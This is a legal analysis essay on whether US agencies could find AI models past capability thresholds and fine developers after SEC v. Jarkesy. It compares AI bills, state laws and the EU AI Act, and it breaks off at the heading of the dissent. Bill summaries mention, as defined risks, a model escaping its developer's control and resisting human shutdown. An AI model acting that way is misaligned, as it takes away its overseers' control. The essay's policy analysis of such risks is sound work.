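# In-house agency rulings on AI capabilities after SEC v. Jarkesy and Axon v. FTC

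## How an agency decides a case, and an example AI statute to test

In agency adjudication, an executive agency, rather than a court, decides a case through its own judges or its head. US federal agencies decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year this way, on matters such as veterans' benefits, health coverage and whether a noncitizen may stay in the country, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Agency Adjudication Offices* (2026). Some agencies also use it to fine companies. The Supreme Court cut back that practice in 2024 in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a case about a fine for securities fraud. *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), a Congressional Research Service survey, found that lower courts have since applied the ruling with different results.

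The ruling matters for AI because Congress could pass a law under which a federal agency decides whether an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability above which the developer must take extra precautions. The agency's formal decision is a capability finding. No court has ruled on a capability finding, so whether an agency that finds the threshold crossed may also punish a developer who disagrees can only be inferred from cases about other industries.

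### From investigation to the court of appeals

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the basic rules for how agencies decide cases. Its full, trial-like procedure applies when Congress calls for a hearing "on the record". Lawyers call this formal adjudication, and the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* uses "informal" for everything else. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, is a good example of an agency that uses formal adjudication. *Beyond Jarkesy*, a 2025 law journal article by SEC commissioner Uyeda and his counsel Marinaro, describes the SEC's process.

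A case starts with an investigation. SEC enforcement staff collect documents and testimony, usually in confidence, and typically explore a settlement. If settlement talks fail, they may ask the commissioners who head the agency to approve a charging document. Under the APA (5 U.S.C. § 554), the agency must tell the accused the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and the facts and law it asserts.

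An administrative law judge (ALJ) employed by the agency then usually hears the evidence. Section 556 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) gives the ALJ power to issue subpoenas, take depositions and rule on evidence. The agency bears the burden of proof because it is asking for the order. The accused company may offer its own evidence, rebut the agency's, and cross-examine witnesses where a full account of the facts requires it. The ALJ may admit almost any oral or documentary evidence.

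ALJs work for the agency whose cases they hear, and Congress has tried to limit the agency's influence over them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Judges*, a main purpose of the position is to keep hearings free from agency coercion. An ALJ may not consult one side privately about a disputed fact or take direction from investigators or prosecutors. Staff who prosecuted a case may not advise on its outcome. But these restrictions do not bind the head of the agency, so the SEC commissioners who voted to bring a case may later decide it.

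Agency heads review an administrative law judge's (ALJ's) decision if either side appeals it or if they choose to review it themselves. Section 557 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the agency head all the powers of the first decision-maker, and SEC commissioners owe the ALJ's rulings no deference. The Administrative Conference of the United States observed in *Senate-Confirmed Officials and Administrative Adjudication* (2024) that Congress typically gives the power to decide cases to Senate-confirmed officials such as agency heads. ALJs hear evidence on those officials' behalf. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, the ALJ issues only a recommended decision, according to the FTC's description of the job.

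A company that loses before the agency head can go to a federal court of appeals. Since *Axon v. FTC* in 2023, it can go to court earlier if it claims that the agency's structure is unconstitutional. Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the court decides questions of law for itself and must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to a constitutional right. It accepts the agency's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Under section 705, the agency or the court may, but need not, postpone an order while the case goes on.

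The steps can take years and produce opposite answers. In September 2010 the SEC charged two employees of an asset manager, John Flannery and James Hopkins, with misleading investors in a bond fund. According to Uyeda and Marinaro, the SEC's chief ALJ held an 11-day hearing with 19 witnesses and cleared both men in 2011. The SEC's enforcement staff appealed to the commissioners, who found the two liable in December 2014 by three votes to two. A year later the court of appeals threw out that decision because substantial evidence did not support it. The case took more than five years, and an AI model at the centre of such a long dispute would be obsolete well before it ended.

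Critics of in-house cases point to how often the agency wins. From October 2010 to March 2015, the SEC won over 90% of its contested cases before its own ALJs and 69% of those in federal court, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Uyeda and Marinaro cite. For fiscal year 2014 alone, SCOTUSblog reports the newspaper's figures as 100% and 61%. The SEC chose where to bring each case, so the two groups may not be comparable and the gap is only suggestive. It is also unclear whether the stronger or weaker cases went in-house. In 2015, one SEC commissioner worried about the perception that the agency was sending its tougher cases to its own judges. Defenders of the system say it is efficient and uses judges who know the subject. I expect the second argument to carry more weight for AI evaluations than for securities fraud, which juries have long handled.

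### What changes in a district court

The SEC can sue in a federal district court, where trials take place, instead of deciding a case itself. Chief Justice Roberts compared the two routes in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024).

| | Case inside the SEC | Suit in federal district court |
|---|---|---|
| Who presides | The commissioners, or an ALJ the agency employs | A judge with life tenure and a protected salary |
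| Discovery (each side's access to the other's evidence) | The SEC's own rules; the ALJ or the commissioners settle disputes | The ordinary rules of federal litigation |
| Evidence | May include hearsay and other material that a court would exclude | Federal Rules of Evidence |
| Who finds the facts | The ALJ, then the commissioners | A jury, if the claim is of a kind that carries one |
| Review of the facts on appeal | Court accepts the agency's findings if the record sufficiently supports them | Court has only limited power to overturn a jury's findings |

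Appeal courts defer to fact-finders on both routes, so the bottom row does not show a difference in deference. Whoever finds the facts first will usually settle them, and in a dispute over a capability finding, the main fact at issue is what the model can do. A developer that gets a jury has a fresh decision-maker on that point, while one that goes through the agency must persuade an appeal court that no reasonable person could have read the test results as the agency did.

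### The example regime

The following statute is hypothetical and does not copy any actual AI law or bill. Congress sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research, meaning they can do the work people now do to build better AI models. An office in the Commerce Department decides whether a given model has crossed it. If so, the developer must report regularly to the office and protect the model against theft. The office may also order a pause in training and fine a developer who disobeys.

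Suppose the office tests a developer's newest model and finds that it crosses the threshold. The developer disagrees, arguing that the model is good at writing code but poor at choosing which experiments to run. The office orders the developer to stop training. The developer continues for 40 days, and the office assesses a civil penalty (a fine paid to the government to punish or deter) of $1 million a day, or $40 million in total. For comparison, the SEC fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000.

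The developer can challenge all this through the route described above, starting with a hearing before a Commerce Department ALJ, followed by an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and then review in a court of appeals. To guarantee that hearing, Congress would have to include the words "on the record" in the statute, and even those might not be enough, because Section 554 exempts proceedings in which the decision rests "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The office could argue that a capability finding rests solely on tests. The developer would reply that someone had to choose the tests and judge what the scores meant, so the decision did not rest *solely* on them. I think the developer has the better argument, but it would be safer for Congress to settle the point in the statute. The example regime assumes that Congress has done so and that the developer gets a full hearing.

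### The constitutional provisions

The Seventh Amendment, in force since 1791, guarantees a jury in federal "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. The phrase comes from a division in the English courts, described in the Congressional Research Service's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). Courts of law generally awarded money damages and used juries, while courts of equity had no juries and gave relief such as injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Seventh Amendment* (2022), the Supreme Court reads the Amendment as preserving the jury right as it stood in English common law when the Amendment was adopted. The right may still apply to claims Congress creates that were unknown in 1791. The most important factor in deciding whether it applies is the remedy the government wants.

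Article III gives the judicial power of the United States to courts whose judges hold office for life. Congress cannot move disputes over "private rights", which include the kinds of claim that English common-law courts heard, from those courts to an agency. It can move disputes over "public rights", which include matters such as tax collection, immigration and public benefits, though the Supreme Court has never fully defined the category. If Congress may properly give a dispute to an agency, the Seventh Amendment does not require a jury there.

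The President's removal power comes from Article II, which requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The argument is that he cannot do this unless he can dismiss the officials who execute them. Many ALJs have removal protection, a statutory rule that their superiors may dismiss them only for stated causes. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, held that the protections of SEC ALJs violated Article II, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Jarkesy Decision and Ramifications for Administrative Proceedings* (2022). The Supreme Court reviewed the same case but did not decide this question. The protection limits the President's control, but it also helps an ALJ rule against the agency.

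### Four acts and four objections

A court could uphold some parts of the example regime and strike down others, because the Commerce office does several different things in it. The SEC's order against Jarkesy also combined several measures. Besides imposing a fine, it told him and his firm to stop violating the law, made the firm give up earnings and barred Jarkesy from the securities industry. The Supreme Court ruled for Jarkesy because the fine entitled him to a jury.

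The finding itself requires no payment and prohibits nothing, but it triggers the reporting and security duties. If a court must later accept the office's view of what the model can do, the developer will probably object that an agency has exercised the judicial power that Article III reserves to courts. That objection is much weaker if the developer can have a *de novo* trial, in which a court decides the facts and the law afresh.

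The order to pause training resembles an injunction, so the Seventh Amendment probably has little bearing on it. The developer would argue instead that only a life-tenured judge may issue such an order against a private company. The government would rely mainly on the public rights exception.

The $40 million fine raises the Seventh Amendment objection. It is meant to punish and deter, and none of it compensates anyone, so it resembles the penalty in *Jarkesy*. Whether the government can still avoid a jury depends on whether a capability threshold is similar to anything common-law courts enforced.

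The **choice of decision-maker** raises the question of whether the President has enough control over the ALJ. If Congress let the office choose between its own ALJ and a district court, that would raise another question. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that Congress had given the SEC that choice without enough guidance, and so had delegated legislative power. Objections like these could undo the finding, the order and the fine together, even if the model did cross the threshold, because the same official would have ruled on all three.

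## Who makes findings and who fines in AI laws and bills

Congress has not enacted anything like the example regime, but several members have proposed parts of it. In November 2026, Tam's *United States* listed federal proposals including independent audits, pre-deployment evaluations and powers to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law. California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own laws.

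Drafters of an AI law have to settle who decides that a duty applies to a developer, who decides that the developer broke it, and who sets the fine. In *Jarkesy*, the SEC did all three. Most drafters have avoided that arrangement by requiring the government to sue for penalties.

| Law or bill | Who decides that a duty applies | Who decides on a breach | Who sets the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Congress, through figures for computing power, revenue and spending | A federal district court | The court, up to $1 million per violation per day |
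| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The Secretary of Commerce, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may not reopen a final order | The same court, up to $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A Homeland Security agency by rule, and the department's Secretary by order | Apparently the department | Apparently the department, up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
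| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, which must approve any change that the Energy Secretary proposes | Probably a federal district court | Probably the court, at least $1 million a day |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, through figures for computing power and revenue | A state court | The court, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, through similar figures | A state court | The court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
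| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU legislature, and the European Commission for the riskiest models | The Commission | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years have heavier duties, and those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending have the heaviest.

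An accountant could check most of these figures, so a jury or anyone else would have little to resolve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the figures by regulation but not lower them. Commerce therefore could not bring under the act a developer whose model took less computing power to train, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

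Developers mostly judge their own models' capabilities. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that sets its own risk thresholds, test its models against them and comply with the framework. Companies in the top tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce, to assess their safeguards at least every six months. Handing this work to private bodies raises a separate delegation question. A bad assessment does not by itself expose the developer to a fine. The penalties for this part of the bill cover conduct such as refusing the assessors access or failing to file a response, but do not expressly cover failing to fix what the assessors criticised.

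The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks these duties for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and may also seek an injunction. State attorneys general who sign up to receive reports under the Act can sue too. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1355, only federal district courts may hear suits for penalties under an Act of Congress, so even a state official's suit would be heard in a court where the Seventh Amendment applies.

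Section 8, by contrast, lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Secretary has to judge both what the model can do and how likely it is to do harm, which makes this the closest thing in the bill to a capability finding.

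The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too immediate. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary may choose a hearing officer to preside. The bill does not require an ALJ or use the words "on the record", so the APA's full trial-like procedure probably would not apply.

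At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define the phrase. In federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil trial. If the evidence is adequate, the Secretary may issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it on new findings.

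The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

A developer that defies an order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General has to sue for the civil penalty in the same D.C. court, which looks like the route *Jarkesy* requires. But section 8(k)(5) bars the court from re-examining the validity of a final order in that suit, so a jury could decide whether the developer kept training but not whether the model was dangerous. In the example regime, the dispute is over whether the model is dangerous, and here an official decides that, subject only to deferential review by a judge.

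The gap is wider for provisional orders, which no court may review until the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional claims. Suppose the Secretary provisionally orders the developer in the example to stop training, the developer continues for 40 days, and the order lapses without a final order. On a literal reading, the Attorney General could still sue for up to $400 million, and the developer could not argue in any court that its model posed no imminent risk. A court might read the clause more generously to avoid that result. Section 8(k)(7) lets courts hear constitutional claims, so the developer could also argue that barring this defense is unconstitutional.

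### Other federal proposals

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Under that draft, too, the federal Attorney General, or in some circumstances a state attorney general, would have had to sue in court for penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors later broke the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

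The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) may come closer to the example regime. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

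Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the department could "charge" a company up to $2 million a day for failing to meet the kill-switch requirement, and that defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. If "charge" means that the department imposes the fine itself, one department would write the coverage rules, order the shutdown and punish disobedience. If the government would have to sue, the bill belongs in the same group as FRONTIER. The sponsors need to specify which they mean, because twenty days of defiance could cost a developer $400 million.

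It is also unclear what would justify an order. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power to act when systems *do* cause certain catastrophic incidents. An incident is much easier to prove than a capability, since officials can point to an event instead of predicting one from test scores.

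An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and forbid anyone to deploy a covered model without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered models, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

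That bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit and no mention of who imposes it. When a statute creates a civil penalty without specifying how the government is to recover it, 28 U.S.C. § 2461(a) allows a civil action. The government would therefore probably have to sue in district court to collect the fine, unless another provision lets the Energy Department impose it. Developers would be fined for refusing to cooperate or for deploying without cooperating, both of which are much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

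Some newer proposals depend on what a model can do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ability to speed up AI research is very close to the threshold in the example regime. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Criminal cases would go to an ordinary criminal court, but under both proposals someone would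 still have to decide whether a model fits the definition.

Two other plans are less developed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a framework under which developers would promptly report serious incidents, including dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement. In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name, which centres on testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither the framework nor the outline has operative clauses, so the sponsors can still choose who would make findings and who would impose fines.

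### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. When the new Congress sits in January 2027, any bill that has not passed will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

FRONTIER was still in committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would also impose disclosure and audit duties on developers that use AI to build better AI with few people involved ("recursive self-improvement"), the subject of the example regime. The reported changes concern the duties and the reach of state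 law, so the enforcement clauses may survive unchanged.

Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also have to be reintroduced, unless Congress passes them in the last weeks of the old session.

A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat votes for it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that overriding President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would be hard without weakening the bill. He also sees less clear signs that kill switches might attract a supermajority. If he is right, the bill that may leave fines to an agency has better prospects than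 its place in the legislative process suggests, and its penalty clause deserves more attention than it has had.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state attorney general enforces it by civil action, according to a summary on JD Supra. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on suits by the attorney general. A proposed successor, "RAISE Act 2.0", would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

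Two other California proposals deal with the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither centres on a state agency ruling that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

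The Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts, even when they enforce a federal right. The Supreme Court held this in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railroad v. Bombolis* (1916), in which an estate sued a railroad in Minnesota under a federal law on injuries to railway workers. Minnesota allowed five-sixths of a civil jury to return a verdict after twelve hours of deliberation, and the railroad argued that the Seventh Amendment required unanimity. The Court has since applied most of the Bill of Rights to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but not the civil jury right. Article III does not bind the states either, because it governs the federal judiciary. States design their own courts, and many of them elect judges for fixed terms.

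A state could therefore let an agency fine an AI developer without violating the federal provisions at issue in *Jarkesy*. It would still owe the developer due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, including a fair decision-maker, and would have to follow its own constitution. The constitutions of California, New York and Illinois guarantee jury trial, but each state's courts decide how far the guarantee goes. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge, without a jury, tries government suits for civil penalties under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. A California court might treat penalties under SB 53 the same way, though the *Nationwide* decision rested partly on the equitable character of those two laws.

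FRONTIER would ban new state obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. Disputes that now fall outside the Seventh Amendment would move to federal court and become subject to it. Trahan's reported rewrite would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, so more state cases would stay where they are.

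### The European Union

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose AI models, up to the limits in the table. American drafters mostly avoid this arrangement. The Commission can also designate a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and then challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. No jury takes part at any stage. An American developer that sells in Europe could face an agency fine there for conduct that, under FRONTIER, the US government would have to take to court.

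### Which regimes *Jarkesy* could reach

After *Jarkesy*, a punitive fine is open to constitutional challenge if a federal agency imposes it on its own authority. Among the federal bills, only the AI Kill Switch Act seems to allow such a fine, and the government could still defend it under the public rights exception. FRONTIER's ordinary fines avoid this problem because a court has to award them, and the June draft's fines avoided it for the same reason. The Hawley–Blumenthal fine probably avoids it too.

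FRONTIER's emergency orders are the hard case because jurors must accept the Secretary of Commerce's finding on the most important fact. A developer would argue that this leaves a jury trial with little meaning. The government would reply that the offence is disobeying an order, that the jury decides every element of that offence, and that judges have always decided whether an order is valid. The Federal Communications Commission's fines avoid this argument because a company that refuses to pay can contest the underlying facts afresh before a jury. FRONTIER doesn't allow this, so its emergency fines may depend on whether Congress can make the Secretary's finding conclusive.

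## Why a fine calls for a jury: SEC v. Jarkesy

On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a civil penalty for securities fraud. The holding covers only securities fraud, but the Court's reasoning about fines is broader, and an AI developer would rely on that reasoning to contest the $40 million fine in the example regime.

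### The SEC's case against Jarkesy

George Jarkesy launched two investment funds between 2007 and 2010 and raised about $24 million from 120 investors. His firm, Patriot28, advised the funds. According to the SEC, Jarkesy and Patriot28 misdescribed the funds' strategy, lied about who audited the funds and who served as their main broker, and overvalued the holdings to charge higher fees. One fund was supposed to put half its capital into life-insurance policies but put in less than a fifth.

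Until 2010 the SEC generally had to sue in federal court to get a civil penalty from someone not registered with it. That year, the Dodd-Frank Act let the agency impose the same penalties itself. The SEC charged Jarkesy in 2013 and kept the case in-house. In 2014 an ALJ ruled against him on every charge, and in 2020 the commissioners largely agreed. They imposed the $300,000 penalty and ordered the firm to give up $685,000 in profits.

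A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit threw out the order in 2022. A dissent from the full court's refusal to rehear the case (*Jarkesy v. SEC*, 2022) lists the lack of a jury among the panel's grounds, along with its holdings on delegation and removal. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the panel reasoned on the jury question that a civil penalty is the kind of remedy common-law courts gave. It did not matter that the SEC had also ordered equitable remedies. The Supreme Court affirmed on the jury ground alone.

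### When a claim is "legal in nature"

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the *Jarkesy* opinion for six justices. The majority first asked whether the SEC's claim was "legal in nature", meaning the type of claim that English courts of law heard. It then asked whether the public rights exception let Congress give the claim to an agency anyway. It held that the exception did not apply, largely because securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

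The Seventh Amendment can apply to claims that Congress created because Justice Story, in *Parsons v. Bedford* (1830), read it as covering every suit outside equity and admiralty (the law of the sea), whatever the suit's form. To decide whether it covers a modern claim, the Court compares the claim's cause of action (the legal ground for suing) and remedy with those of the old courts.

The purpose of a money remedy determines whether it is legal or equitable. Courts of equity could make a defendant return money he had wrongly obtained, which restores the position before the wrong, but only courts of law could impose money penalties to punish. A payment meant to punish or deter is therefore a legal remedy. A payment with mixed purposes probably is too, because the Court treats a sanction as punishment unless it serves solely to remedy harm.

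Roberts pointed to several signs that the penalties in the securities statutes were meant to punish. They depended on factors such as whether the misconduct was deliberate, whether the defendant had broken the law before and whether others needed deterring. The maximum rose with the defendant's culpability through three tiers, up to $725,000 per violation, and the SEC could reach the top tier without proving that any investor had lost money. The SEC also did not have to give any of the money to victims. Roberts wrote that the remedy was "all but dispositive" of whether the defendant was entitled to a jury.

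The similarity between the SEC's claims and common-law fraud confirmed the result. Congress had borrowed the word "fraud" and other common-law terms, and judges had long read the securities laws with common-law fraud in mind. The Court thought the two were close enough despite some differences. For example, the SEC does not have to show that anyone suffered harm, and its burden of proof is lighter than the one courts traditionally required for fraud.

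### A dispute over wetlands

Much of this reasoning about fines comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tull v. United States* (1987), whose facts are closer than Jarkesy's to a dispute over an AI threshold. The government sued Tull, a property developer, under the Clean Water Act for dumping fill on wetlands in Virginia without a permit. Tull admitted that he had placed the fill without a permit but denied that the land was wetland. The government conceded that the experts' disagreements about the fill raised questions of fact for a trial. An AI developer who admits to training a model but denies that it crossed the threshold would be in much the same position.

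The Act allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and the government asked for the maximum of $22.89 million. After a 15-day trial without a jury, the judge imposed $325,000. The Supreme Court held that Tull should have had a jury to decide whether he was liable.

English courts treated suits for civil penalties as a type of action in debt, a claim for money owed that went before a jury. The government argued that public nuisance was a better comparison, in which the Crown asked a court of equity to stop someone from blocking a waterway or polluting a neighbourhood. The Court found both comparisons reasonable and did not choose between them, because the remedy mattered more than the closest eighteenth-century match. An AI developer would therefore not have to find an old lawsuit that resembles a dispute over a capability threshold.

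The government also argued that the penalty was incidental to the injunction it had requested. The Court replied that courts of equity could not enforce penalties, even incidental ones, and that $22 million was hardly incidental to an injunction covering 6,000 of more than a million square feet. A defendant who faces both remedies in one suit keeps the right to a jury on every issue common to both. If the government sued an AI developer for a fine and an order to stop training, a jury would probably decide, for both purposes, whether the model had crossed the threshold.

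But the Court held in *Tull* that Congress may let a judge set the amount of a fine, since Congress could have fixed the sum itself and judges traditionally weigh matters such as the seriousness of a violation. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed. He knew of no precedent for having a jury decide civil liability and a judge decide the amount, and he pointed out that juries set even punitive damages. The *Jarkesy* majority relied heavily on *Tull* without questioning this part of it.

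Juries do not decide every penalty case. In *Hepner v. United States* (1909), the Court allowed a trial judge to direct a verdict for the government because nobody contradicted its evidence.

### The $40 million fine

The fine in the example regime is almost certainly legal in nature, because it punishes the violator and doesn't compensate anyone. Like the Clean Water Act penalty, it grows with each day of violation. A fine of $1 million a day would be a punishment whether Congress based the threshold on automating AI research, help with biological weapons or computing power.

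Capability thresholds do not borrow from the common law as the securities laws borrowed from fraud, so the developer would lack the confirmation Jarkesy had that the Seventh Amendment applied. *Tull* suggests that the amendment can apply without it. But the government would also cite the lack of a common-law basis when arguing for the public rights exception, so the developer could win on the remedy and still be denied a jury.

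A jury trial might also help the developer less than it hopes. Under the Clean Water Act, Tull had broken the law only if the land was wetland, so the disputed fact was part of the violation. In the example regime, the violation is disobeying an order. If Congress made the order binding whether or not the capability finding was correct, as the FRONTIER Act does with final emergency orders, the only fact left for the jury would be the disobedience, which the developer would have admitted, and a judge could direct a verdict as in *Hepner*. For a jury to decide the dispute over the model's abilities, the developer needs a statute that makes crossing the threshold part of the violation, or a ruling that the Constitution requires it.

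After a finding of liability, the judge could choose any amount within the limits Congress set. The judge in Tull imposed about 1.4% of the maximum. The same proportion of $40 million would be under $600,000, which would be negligible for a large AI company. Congress could prevent such small fines by setting a fixed daily fine instead of a maximum.

### A fee instead of a fine

The government might try to avoid the jury by charging the developer a fee that is not a punishment. Suppose the office billed it $3 million for testing the model and monitoring the 40 days of training. If the bill matched the office's actual costs and did not rise with the developer's fault, it would lack the features that made the SEC's penalty punitive.

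The label alone would not be enough, since the Court looks at the substance of a claim. In *Tull* the government argued that the penalty was really an order to surrender profits, which courts of equity could make, because the judge had multiplied the number of lots sold by the profit on each. The Court rejected the comparison because the Clean Water Act authorised punishment and the judge had also fined Tull $35,000 for filling land on which he made no profit. Commerce could not turn the $40 million into cost recovery by showing afterwards that it had spent a lot on the case. If it billed for its costs and added a surcharge to discourage future violations, the whole bill would probably count as punishment.

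Even a genuine fee might be legal in nature. Roberts described money damages, which normally compensate, as the typical common-law remedy, and the Court in *Tull* described the action in debt as a way to recover money owed under a statute, which includes an unpaid fee. The government would have a better chance arguing that charging fees falls within the public rights exception, which covers the collection of revenue.

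An order to surrender profits is closer to the orders that courts of equity made. But it would recover little from a developer that had only trained its model, because a model usually earns nothing until its developer releases or uses it. Cost recovery may be a good way to pay for testing, but it would not replace the fine, because a developer that expected to gain more than $3 million from 40 days of training would pay and keep training.

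### Justice Gorsuch on judges and procedure

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the majority but thought the SEC's process failed on two further grounds. He wrote that Article III entitles a defendant to an independent judge, and that the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment entitles him to the customary procedures of a court before the government takes his property.

He used Jarkesy's case to show what a defendant loses in-house. The SEC gave Jarkesy 700 gigabytes of documents, which he said would take two people more than four decades to read, and the ALJ gave him ten months to prepare. The ALJ then needed six extra months for her decision because the case was so large and complex. While Jarkesy's appeal was before the commissioners, SEC enforcement staff opened confidential memos that the commissioners' advisers had written about it. The SEC's rules generally allowed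 five oral depositions, compared with ten in court. Limits like these could hurt an AI developer that wanted to question the people who designed and scored the government's tests.

Gorsuch's argument could also apply more broadly than the majority's, to an order to pause training without a fine. If such an order deprives the developer of property, the developer could invoke due process and Article III. But only two justices signed the concurrence, and neither it nor the majority opinion addresses such an order.

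He also quoted advice from 1941 that would be useful to a drafter who wants to keep agency fines. A committee overseen by Attorney General Robert Jackson, who soon joined the Supreme Court, recommended that anyone an agency fines should at least be able to have a federal district court decide the matter *de novo*. The committee thought only this would settle doubts about whether the procedure was constitutional.

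### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

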